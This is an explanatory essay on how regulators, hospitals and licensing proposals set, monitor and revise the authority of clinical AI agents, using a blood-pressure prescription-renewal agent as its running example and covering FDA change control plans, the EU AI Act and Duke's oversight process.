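# Setting and revising the authority of clinical AI agents from their measured performance

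## What authority and influence mean for a clinical AI agent

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that pursues a clinical or administrative goal over several steps, using tools or taking actions. Most current examples run on a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, which developers connect to patient records, drug databases and ordering systems. An older clinical program might only calculate a risk score. An agent handling a request for more blood-pressure tablets can look up the existing prescription, ask the patient about side effects, read the latest kidney tests, and then send the renewal to a pharmacy or hand the case to a doctor. Someone has to decide how many of those steps the agent may complete without a clinician, and whether to raise that limit if it performs well or lower it if it performs badly.

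The blood-pressure agent is a convenient running example because its task is narrow, the drugs are familiar, and Utah has run supervised pilots of very similar agents since October 2025.

### Agentic and autonomous

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, set a fairly strict test for calling a system "agentic". It has to plan towards a goal, keep track of context, choose its tools or actions, evaluate the results, and adapt its next step. A fixed chain of language-model calls does not qualify, however many tools it uses. Baydili and colleagues treat autonomy separately, as how much control and oversight people keep.

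An agent's agency and autonomy can vary independently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has very little agency and a lot of autonomy. A hospital equivalent would be software that scans every overnight potassium result and can only raise a flag. An agent that has access to records, guidelines and order forms but asks a physician before each step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the same distinction to regulated settings, found no systematic account of how designers can adjust either property.

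Capability is a third, separate concept. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how well an agent performs a task, which is not enough to decide whether it should be allowed to perform the task alone. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work on industrial systems at ExxonMobil, propose judging capability and permission separately. A reviewer first rates what the agent can do, which sets the highest level of permission it can receive. The reviewer then picks a level at or below that maximum by weighing the possible harm, how far people can reverse the agent's actions, and who answers for failures. Human organisations already do this when they require a capable junior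 employee to get a signature before doing a job. The separation also lets an organisation raise or lower the permission later without rating the agent's abilities again.

Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored program code as reversible and a control command to a chemical plant as irreversible. Some medical actions are harder to classify because they start out reversible and become irreversible. For example, a pharmacy can cancel a prescription renewal at first, but nobody can undo the doses the patient has already taken.

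### The parts of authority

An agent's authority is what it may do, for which patients, and with how much human review. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use the term "bounded autonomy" for nearly the same idea. They ask for explicit boundaries on clinical scope, the power to act and the risk of the decision, along with stop points and routes for escalation, which means handing a case from an agent to a clinician or another agent. In their example, an agent that watches patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends by itself, but it must consult a clinician before it adjusts a dose or orders a scan.

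For the renewal agent, those boundaries consist of four settings: permitted actions, eligible patients, the type of review, and the power to escalate or stop. Suppose a clinic begins cautiously by letting the agent renew lisinopril and amlodipine, two common blood-pressure drugs, at the existing dose for adults under 65 with stable readings and normal kidney tests. A physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and the agent sends any case with a systolic reading above 160 to a person.

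The clinic could widen only the agent's permitted actions, for instance by letting it order an overdue kidney test or propose a higher dose. Baydili and colleagues insist that placing an order is a different level of agency from drafting one for a clinician to approve, even when the text of the order is identical.

Or the clinic could keep the agent's actions fixed and admit patients over 65. The software would be the same and the physician would still sign, but the clinic's record of good renewals would come entirely from younger people. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested a diagnostic agent on two sets of cases drawn from hospital records and found it less accurate for older age groups than for younger adults in both sets. The analysis was descriptive and could not separate bias in the model from the greater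 complexity of older patients' cases. Either explanation is a reason for the clinic to collect fresh evidence.

Changing only the type of review could mean, for example, sending renewals straight to the pharmacy and having the physician check them the next morning. One agent can also have different review settings for different actions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, on kidney care, recommends sorting actions by clinical risk into those an agent may execute automatically, those a clinician must confirm, and those that require escalation. Under that scheme, the renewal agent might follow up on a missing blood test automatically but still need approval for the prescription.

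The last setting covers both the agent's duty to hand over and other people's power to make it stop. The clinic might lower the systolic limit from 160 to 150, which sends more patients to a physician but leaves the drugs, the eligibility rules and the review unchanged. It might also give pharmacists a direct way to send back a doubtful renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes both powers and duties for that state's pilots. The tool must stop and pass on any case beyond its limits, and a patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. The office also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, which is sensible because every escalation requires the company to provide a physician's time.

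Evidence for one setting does not automatically apply to the others. For example, five hundred sound renewals at an unchanged dose are good evidence of how an agent handles that task, but very little evidence of how it would handle dose increases.

### Types of review

Before an agent affects care, a hospital can use silent running, in which someone scores the agent's outputs but no one acts on them. The renewal agent would receive real requests and record what it would have done, while physicians handled those requests as usual. Its mistakes would pose no risk to patients. However, silent running cannot show how physicians behave when they see the agent's draft, or what happens to patients who receive its renewals.

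Under advance review, a clinician approves each action before it takes effect. Of the four arrangements, only this one can stop a bad renewal in a live case before the patient gets the drug, but it saves the least labour. Baydili and colleagues argue that oversight is most useful before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and they see little value in a nominal sign-off at the end.

With retrospective review, the agent acts first and a clinician checks every case afterwards. The clinic can still count errors as fully as under advance review, but by the time it finds an error in a renewal, the patient may have been taking the wrong tablets for days. The time until a case is checked is therefore part of the safety case in a way that it is not under advance review.

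A spot check covers only a sample of the agent's past actions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its being titled a draft, starts with advance review, moves to retrospective review, and ends with physicians checking 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Samples of that size are likely to catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are faulty, a random 5 percent sample has about a 23 percent chance of including at least one of them.

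### PHTI's four levels

Many writers combine all these settings into a single scale. The version most relevant to blood pressure comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which held a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies in November 2025 and published its report in February 2026.

| Level | PHTI's example in blood-pressure care | State of use, according to PHTI |
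|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | A device displays readings; the clinician decides on any change | Most existing tools sit at level 1 or 2 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI recommends a change in medication or escalates abnormal values; a clinician must approve | As above |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The AI tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm; clinicians step in only if readings cross a safety threshold | Limited in practice |
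| 4. Full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight | Hypothetical |

PHTI sees growing evidence for levels 3 and 4 and points to randomised trials in which level 1 and 2 tools improved adherence to guidelines and modestly lowered blood pressure. Those trials support levels 3 and 4 less than they appear to, because a clinician stood between the software and the patient, and the results reflect both the clinician and the software. For level 3, the report cites a trial of automated lifestyle coaching that had no comparison group and did not involve prescribing.

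A ladder is useful shorthand, but each rung changes several settings at once, so it describes mixed cases poorly. A renewal agent that sends prescriptions on its own, never changes a dose, and has a physician check every case the next day does not fit any of the four rungs. PHTI's own account of the Utah pilot has this problem. It describes renewals "without any human involvement", but the signed agreement has physicians review every early case and a sample of the later ones.

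### Influence

Influence is how much an agent's output counts in a decision that other agents or people also shape. A practical test is whether the decision would have changed if the agent had given a different answer.

Suppose the clinic replaces its single renewal agent with a committee, meaning several agents that answer the same clinical question and combine their answers. The first of its three members concentrates on kidney and potassium results, the second on drug interactions, and the third on the patient's account of symptoms. Each votes to renew or to refer the case to a physician, and a coordinating program follows the majority. None of the three can send anything to a pharmacy, but the third decides what happens to the patient whenever the first two disagree. If the first two each vote to renew in 90 percent of cases, independently of one another, they will disagree in 18 percent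 of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and those are probably the hard ones.

The coordinating program may also give each agent a weight, the number by which it multiplies that agent's vote. Developers can derive weights from past performance in various ways, but an agent's weight is an unreliable measure of its influence. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first agent outvotes the other two and decides every case. With weights of 2, 2 and 1, any two agents make a majority, so the agent with a weight of 1 has as much voting power as each of the others. Shared errors also affect influence. Baydili and colleagues warn that additional agents can bring correlated reasoning and duplicated mistakes. Two agents built on the same language model may vote together, and the third agent's vote then rarely changes the outcome.

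An agent can also influence a decision without voting on it. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a patient's question to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge and builds its reply from the answer. The second agent never interacts with the patient, but it may supply all the substance of the reply. Agents can influence people's decisions in the same way. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an agent at the advice-only level takes no action on its surroundings, but they still list the hazard that bad advice can degrade the human decision. A physician who approves 99 of every 100 drafts has kept all the authority, but we cannot tell from the approval rate alone how much of the deciding the physician still does.

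A hospital that audits only permissions can miss a change in influence. If a programmer changes the committee's weights from 2, 2 and 1 to 3, 1 and 1, the first agent alone decides every vote, though no agent's permissions have changed.

### Operational and decisional trust

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust in a medical agent. Operational trust concerns whether the system is well governed, including who controls the data, whether the software version stays stable, and whether auditors can trace what happened. Decisional trust concerns whether a clinician can rely on a particular output. The renewal agent might have complete logs and sound privacy controls and still make the wrong decision about the patient whose kidneys have begun to fail.

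Their experiment is one example of a test of decisional trust. In each of 551 cases built from hospital records, the agent interviewed a simulated patient, requested examinations and tests, and named one of seven diseases. The researchers ran each case five times and scored how consistent the five diagnoses were. They then simulated a rule under which the agent would handle a case alone only if its consistency score reached 0.90. The agent kept 272 cases, or 49.4 percent, and diagnosed 98.9 percent of them correctly, with three errors. The other 279 went to clinicians. The agent had diagnosed 230 of those correctly and 49 incorrectly, so most of the referrals turned out to be unnecessary.

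Consistency also tracked accuracy better than the model's own probability estimates did when the researchers withheld the patient's initial history. Accuracy dropped from 90.6 to 70.2 percent and consistency fell with it, while the probability estimates shifted much less and rose for pneumonia. None of the tests involved live patients, and a consistent agent can still be wrong. On a harder set of published case reports, the best result was 89.9 percent accuracy on the 32 percent of cases the agent kept, and physicians found several errors in which it had settled firmly on a familiar but wrong diagnosis.

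### Grant, monitor, judge, revise

Authority that depends on performance follows a cycle in which people grant an agent defined powers, monitor what it does with them, judge the results, and then widen, keep, narrow or withdraw those powers. PHTI's participants compared this to the training of hospital residents, who earn independence as they demonstrate competence. They also wanted minimum safety standards that could become stricter if adverse events increased.

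For the renewal agent, monitoring might produce an agreement rate, the share of its decisions that a reviewing clinician endorses. To judge the agent, the clinic needs a reference standard to score those decisions against, such as an expert panel or the patient's later blood pressure. It also needs to set thresholds beforehand. An advancement criterion is the measured result that the agent must reach before its authority widens, and a withdrawal trigger is the result or event that narrows or ends that authority. The cycle has to continue after a successful grant because of drift, a change in patients, data or practice that alters a system's performance after deployment. How strict the thresholds should be is unsettled. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* reports that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should scale with autonomy.

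Several bodies can set and revise an agent's authority, at very different speeds. A device regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), controls the product and the medical uses its maker may claim for it. PHTI notes that the FDA already allows some kinds of model change without a new submission. A licensing authority controls who may practise. In Utah, the AI office can grant a pilot only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. The permission covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the office may end it at any time. Within those limits, a hospital can restrict the renewal agent to two drugs where the regulator would allow twenty, or switch it off on one ward. Dinc and Ardic expect such boundaries to vary with local practice and institutional capacity.

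The fastest of them is the software that coordinates the agents, which can send a case to a physician or discount an agent's vote within seconds, without anyone signing off. Zhang and colleagues would leave its thresholds under the institution's control, but their own checks suggest that authority could easily shift by accident. When they replaced the component that compares the wording of repeated diagnoses but kept the consistency threshold at 0.85, the share of cases the agent would handle alone rose from 62.6 to 73.9 percent, with no matching gain in accuracy.

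## Rules in force for granting, changing and withdrawing authority

A hospital may be ready to give an agent more authority before the law allows it, or may want to withdraw authority that the law still permits. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes American oversight as spread across medical-device regulation and certification of health-record software, with no single comprehensive statute. The European Union has a general AI law on top of its device and data-protection rules. Hospitals add their own policies. Only 12 of the 58 sources in Li and colleagues' review evaluated systems with an agent's typical abilities, such as using tools or carrying out several steps.

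### How an FDA change control plan works

A medical device manufacturer must generally send the FDA a new marketing submission if a change to the device affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in advance, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. Congress added these plans to the device statute in December 2022, according to the guidance text reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024).

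FDA issued the current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year. It divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The guidance makes recommendations, but a plan has legal force once FDA has authorised it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the guidance for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* and note that some modifications still require a new submission.

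Suppose the blood-pressure renewal agent is an authorised device, and its maker expects to retrain the component that judges whether a patient's home readings are stable. The maker lists that change and the reason for it in the description of modifications. The maker also states there whether software or a person will install the update, whether every site will get the same version, and how often updates will come. FDA recommends keeping the description to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.

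For testing, the modification protocol sets out the data, the methods of analysis and the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must reach before release. Each planned change needs its own test. In an appendix, FDA also asks how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each version and detect worse performance in a subgroup after an update, and whether it has criteria or a plan for returning devices to the previous version. FDA lets the manufacturer set the figures, so the trigger for withdrawing an update can be much vaguer than the acceptance criteria unless a reviewer insists on a precise one.

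In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control those risks. To authorise the plan, the FDA must be satisfied about both the device and every modification in the plan before the manufacturer makes any of them.

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to check that the plan includes the change and that its staff followed the protocol. If so, it records the change in its quality system, updates the labelling and releases the new version. If the change is in the plan but the staff departed from the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Deviating from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

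FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including an intensive-care monitor whose maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original. If the tests succeed, the maker can release the new version. In a second scenario, the maker discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. This ability does not expand the monitor's permitted use, and the maker needs a new submission to advertise it because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

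In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission here too. Without this requirement, a company that had promised to score its renewal agent against an expert panel could switch to the agreement rate among its own physicians after seeing which number looked better.

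### Whether a plan could include more autonomy

FDA considers three types of change suitable: improvements in measured performance, new or altered inputs, and certain changes of use, such as a version for a particular subpopulation within the population already authorised. Reducing human review is not among them. FDA also says it will consider plans in which software installs its own updates, but these concern how the device is updated, so an agent could receive automatic updates every night and still need a physician's signature for every prescription.

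All planned changes must stay within the device's intended use, and in general within its "indications for use", the formal statement of the condition and patients the device is for. FDA believes that most changes to the indications would be hard to assess in advance. If the renewal agent's indications already cover all adults, its maker might be able to plan a version tuned for patients over 65, but moving from renewals at an unchanged dose to dose increases looks much more like a new use.

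FDA's closest example for the type of review is software that analyses images of skin lesions for primary-care clinicians. The maker wants to offer it directly to patients and have it send them to a dermatologist when a lesion looks suspicious. Although the analysis of the lesion stays the same, FDA says the patient-facing version brings many new risks that the plan had not addressed and would need a new submission.

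The example is not conclusive, because this maker had not put the patient-facing version in its plan. A more ambitious company could ask the FDA from the start for an intended use that covers renewals both with and without advance review, and specify in the plan the results a site needs before it can drop advance review. This would make an advancement criterion a condition of the device's authorisation. But the FDA would have to be satisfied about renewals without advance review before the agent had issued any renewals at all. The record from use could later confirm the FDA's decision, but could hardly be the main reason for it. On this reading, a change in autonomy could fit inside a plan only where the evidence for it was already strong, which is where a staged approach is least necessary.

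Narrowing authority is easier than widening it. A manufacturer can skip a planned change without deviating from its plan, and the plan can include a way to return to an older version. Hospitals have less of a role because the plan is an arrangement between FDA and the manufacturer, although FDA's appendix includes a question about whether users can opt out of an update. A clinic's five hundred carefully reviewed renewals count towards the plan only if the manufacturer collects them as the protocol prescribes.

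*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly describes the change control plan as an important advance, but one suited mainly to planned and bounded change. It presents the plan as less suited to systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that outside companies supply, because revisions to the model and local configuration can change such a system's behaviour in unplanned ways.

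### When human review decides what counts as a device

Decision-support software for health professionals can fall outside the statutory definition of a device, and so never go through the FDA, if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA issued final guidance on this category in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* includes the same consideration in its account of the agency's approach, alongside the software's function, intended use and risk.

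Changing how a professional reviews software's output can change the software's legal category. A renewal agent that shows a physician its recommendation, the kidney tests and the relevant guideline might qualify as non-device decision support. If the clinic then lets the same agent send prescriptions by itself, the physician no longer reviews its recommendations independently, and the argument for the exemption no longer holds. Six months of good drafts would not settle whether the agent may act alone, since the FDA would never have examined it in either role.

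The exemption also depends on whether the clinician *can* check the recommendation. A busy physician may approve almost everything without checking, and the software could still be exempt.

The products that have got furthest with the FDA keep a clinician closely involved. In 2026 the agency gave Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale, to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both draft preliminary findings or report text for a radiologist to review. The FDA cleared UpDoc's language-model product in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes the device as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. With that design, the FDA could clear a conversational system without relying on a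 language model to choose the treatment.

### What the FDA is considering for agents

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other new content. The announcement asked for views on risk, evidence before sale, monitoring after sale and related topics (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists considerations for agentic AI as one category of the paper's 26 questions. The paper is not binding, and the agency states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

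The paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. Independence increases from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. In the examples Innolitics reports, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information.

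This improves on a single ladder of autonomy because it separates what the agent does from what happens if it is wrong. A lisinopril renewal and an insulin adjustment can have the same level of review and still call for different evidence. But some agents are hard to place on the activity axis. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action, while Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts full autonomy with *continuous* clinician supervision. A renewal agent under retrospective review fits neither description well, just as it fitted none of PHTI's four levels.

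The agency is also considering whether software used by patients deserves a higher risk rating, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says a long exchange might become more directive as it goes on. An agent could therefore move up the activity axis within a single chat without anyone changing its permissions. The agency also treats both too little and too much escalation as potential safety problems. For example, a renewal agent that sent every patient to the emergency department would be unsafe even if it made few prescribing errors.

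The FDA is considering requiring evidence before sale from competence tests loosely modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. Proposals for licensing take that comparison much further. Innolitics lists ten elements for laboratory-style testing, including escalation, staying within scope, dosing calculations and performance across subgroups. The element for agents covers whether the system plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a human before an irreversible action. The tests would apply to the finished product as a hospital would use it, not just to the language model inside.

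Clinical confirmation would follow, ranging from tests on past cases and silent running to prospective studies. The FDA would expect more confirmation for riskier uses. If the FDA adopted this approach, a company seeking more autonomy for its product would have a clearer idea of what evidence to produce, but it would still be applying for a defined product with a defined use.

The FDA's questions about monitoring are the most relevant to revising authority. The agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and look for drift. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software agents could do some of the monitoring.

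Innolitics strongly favours accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It has an interest in the answer, since it advises companies that want cheaper routes to market and proposed much the same trade to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024. Its argument about the limits of premarket studies is a good one for software that changes often, but monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. For an agent that prescribes, accepting less evidence at the start makes sense only if someone has already decided which result will stop the agent and can act on that result quickly.

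The paper also covers changes after authorisation, where the FDA comes closest to answering the complaint that its plans suit fixed products. A manufacturer could retest a modified device on the same capabilities as before, possibly through a change control plan. The FDA asks separately what should happen when the company behind the foundation model makes the change, since the device manufacturer may not control the timing or even hear about it. Innolitics had suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch such changes. Nightly testing would help to show that an agent should keep its current authority, but not whether that authority should be expanded.

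Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that patients, providers and medtech firms had sent in hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants them refined, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA not to call software a "device" unless it meets the legal definition, a distinction that matters a great deal to companies whose products only advise.

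Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Companies are waiting. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman, quoted by MedTech Dive. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has since said the goal is formal policy guidance on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. Until that guidance is issued, the existing rules and change control plans for devices also apply to agents.

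### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the organisation that uses a system more of the responsibility for stopping it. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess, as well as some uses the Act names directly, such as triage of emergency patients. Like the FDA, the EU relies on the company that makes the product, the "provider", to show before sale that the product meets the requirements. A hospital that uses the product is a "deployer" and has separate duties.

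Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match each system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

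The Article does not require advance review of each action in ordinary clinical use. A European clinic could probably argue that next-morning checks are adequate for low-risk renewals but not for insulin. However, the power to reverse an output does not help once the patient has taken the tablets.

Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health or safety, it must tell the provider and the public authority without undue delay and suspend use. A hospital therefore need not wait for the manufacturer to agree that anything is wrong before it stops the system. The Article sets no measured threshold for "reason to think", which could be a single alarming renewal or a slow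 rise in the error rate, so a hospital that wants a usable withdrawal trigger has to write one itself.

Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems. This could be important for a committee of agents, because agents that each pass their own tests may still mislead one another.

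The Act has a close equivalent to the FDA's change control plan. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act therefore has the same difficulty as the FDA's plan with an agent whose tasks grow in unplanned ways. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* raises questions about how to define a material change, how to monitor systems that update continuously, and who is responsible for ongoing oversight.

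These duties have been adopted but do not yet apply, because a July 2026 law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act names directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital that suspends an agent does so under device law, national rules or its own policy.

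### Duke's checkpoints and the Joint Commission's guidance

Hospitals can set stricter requirements than either regulator for evidence from the site where a tool will be used. Duke Health in North Carolina has run a process called ABCDS Oversight (short for "algorithm-based clinical decision support") since January 2021. It managed 52 models when Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) described it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*.

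A model at Duke goes through development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment, with a checkpoint between stages. Before the model leaves development, its team needs evidence from past data that it works. In silent evaluation, the model runs silently on current patients to test whether the earlier results hold up on live data. In effectiveness evaluation, a limited group of users works with the model, and the team checks whether it helps care in practice. Once in general use, the model is monitored periodically, and the oversight body can retire it.

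Here a hospital body grants authority, and that authority depends on local results. This is much closer to the cycle of granting and revising than a one-time product authorisation is. The sequence also separates accurate prediction from improved care, a difference that a good test score can hide. A model may predict accurately in silent testing and still fail to improve care because clinicians ignore it or have no useful response to it.

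But Duke designed the process for prediction models, whose output is typically a score or an alert that a clinician acts on. The renewal agent could pass through the same stages for lisinopril at an unchanged dose. If the clinic later added dose increases, silent evaluation would have to start again for the new action, and the effectiveness stage would have to test agents that act, not only those that inform. A hospital could treat each expansion of an agent's authority as a new model. This would be cautious, and workable for two or three changes a year, but probably unworkable for an agent that gets a new tool every month.

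In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They recommend that hospitals set up a formal governance structure, check for risk and bias, train staff, protect patients' data and continue to monitor quality. They also encourage hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially, so that others can learn from them.

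The guidance is voluntary and covers healthcare AI in general. A hospital that follows it still has to decide which error rate is too high, who reviews the agent's cases, and whether the night pharmacist may switch the agent off without calling anyone. If the agent prescribes around the clock, the hospital probably needs to settle the pharmacist's authority first.

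## Proposals to license or certify clinical agents

The FDA and the EU both treat an agent mainly as a product that its maker must describe and test before sale. Several groups would treat it more like a junior clinician, who starts under close supervision and gains independence on the job. Others would grant authority for particular tasks, or adjust it to each patient's condition.

### Licensing on the model of clinicians

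*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) starts from the wide range of tasks that generative models can perform. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but a single language model can support both diagnosis and treatment. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third supply a plug-in, with no clear rule about who is responsible for the result. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, has summarized what Bressman and colleagues would borrow from the licensing of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

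The renewal agent would first take technical tests of predefined competencies, equivalent to a doctor's board examinations. It would then work under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", as a resident does. Its licence would list the permitted functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy, with guidance on how closely a clinician must supervise each function. A hospital could grant narrower privileges than the licence allows, and could switch the agent off if it missed a local quality threshold.

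Bressman and colleagues propose that developers rerun updated benchmarks each year and report clinical results to a licensing board. The board could put an agent on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models. They would like this to be a new federal board. The FDA could keep its role before sale, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

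The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for riskier functions, while the developer would become liable as the agent gained autonomy. This may be the scheme's most useful provision, because a company that asks for more autonomy for its agent also takes on more of the liability for its mistakes.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related proposal in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it would work in a rural clinic that had lost most of its physicians. The agent would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. Its first licence would last one or two years and might let it take histories and recommend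 next steps in that setting, but not prescribe without a clinician.

Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to certify such agents. Developer fees would fund the office, and the bodies that accredit residencies and hospitals would help set the standards. Certification would bind the states, but they would still control scope of practice and supervision. A state could presumably accept that the renewal agent is competent and still require a physician's signature on every renewal.

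### Where the comparison with clinicians holds and fails

Licensing suits clinical agents in one important respect: it allows for practitioners' mistakes and includes ongoing monitoring. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) notes that generative models can err much as people do, through missing knowledge or a lapse of judgement. A licensing board can also impose intermediate penalties, such as restricting an agent to fewer drugs instead of taking it off the market.

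The examination is a weaker part of the comparison. A medical graduate who passes has also spent years with patients, and people with the abilities that an examination tests tend to have others that it doesn't test, but software may not. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, point out that language models have passed licensing examinations and still falter under the uncertainty of real clinical reasoning. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, cite a benchmark of 100 long tasks in electronic health records on which the best agent succeeded in 46 percent. Bergman's median score is a demanding test of knowledge, since about half of human test-takers miss it, but it doesn't show whether the agent can put an order in the right patient's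 chart, so the supervised period has to supply that evidence.

Unlike a physician, an agent can be copied to many clinics. Suppose a physician handles 40 prescription renewals a day and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000, or about one every 25 working days. An agent with the same error rate, handling 40 renewals a day in each of 2,000 clinics, would make 80 such mistakes a day. Each patient's risk is the same, but the agent's mistakes may share a cause, such as misreading one laboratory's units. They could then harm similar patients everywhere before any single clinic had seen enough cases to notice. Copying can also help, because a fault found in one clinic can be fixed in all of them.

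Discipline is also more complicated for an agent than for a doctor. Colleagues can usually cover for a suspended doctor, but suspending the agent would stop renewals in 2,000 clinics at once, which might make a board hesitate. A company could also retire a disciplined model and apply again with a successor, so the public database would need to track companies as well as models.

The 2,000 clinics also differ from the few centres that supervised the agent. Bergman would therefore license the agent for a particular setting and require local validation. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning tool, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold in a hospital's own patients. This approach is safer, but if every clinic needs its own supervised period, much of the advantage of copying the agent is lost.

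An agent updated weekly would go through about 50 versions between annual tests. Doctors also change over a year, but rarely suddenly. A board could license one fixed version or require a retest after each significant change. The second option is similar to the FDA's change control plan.

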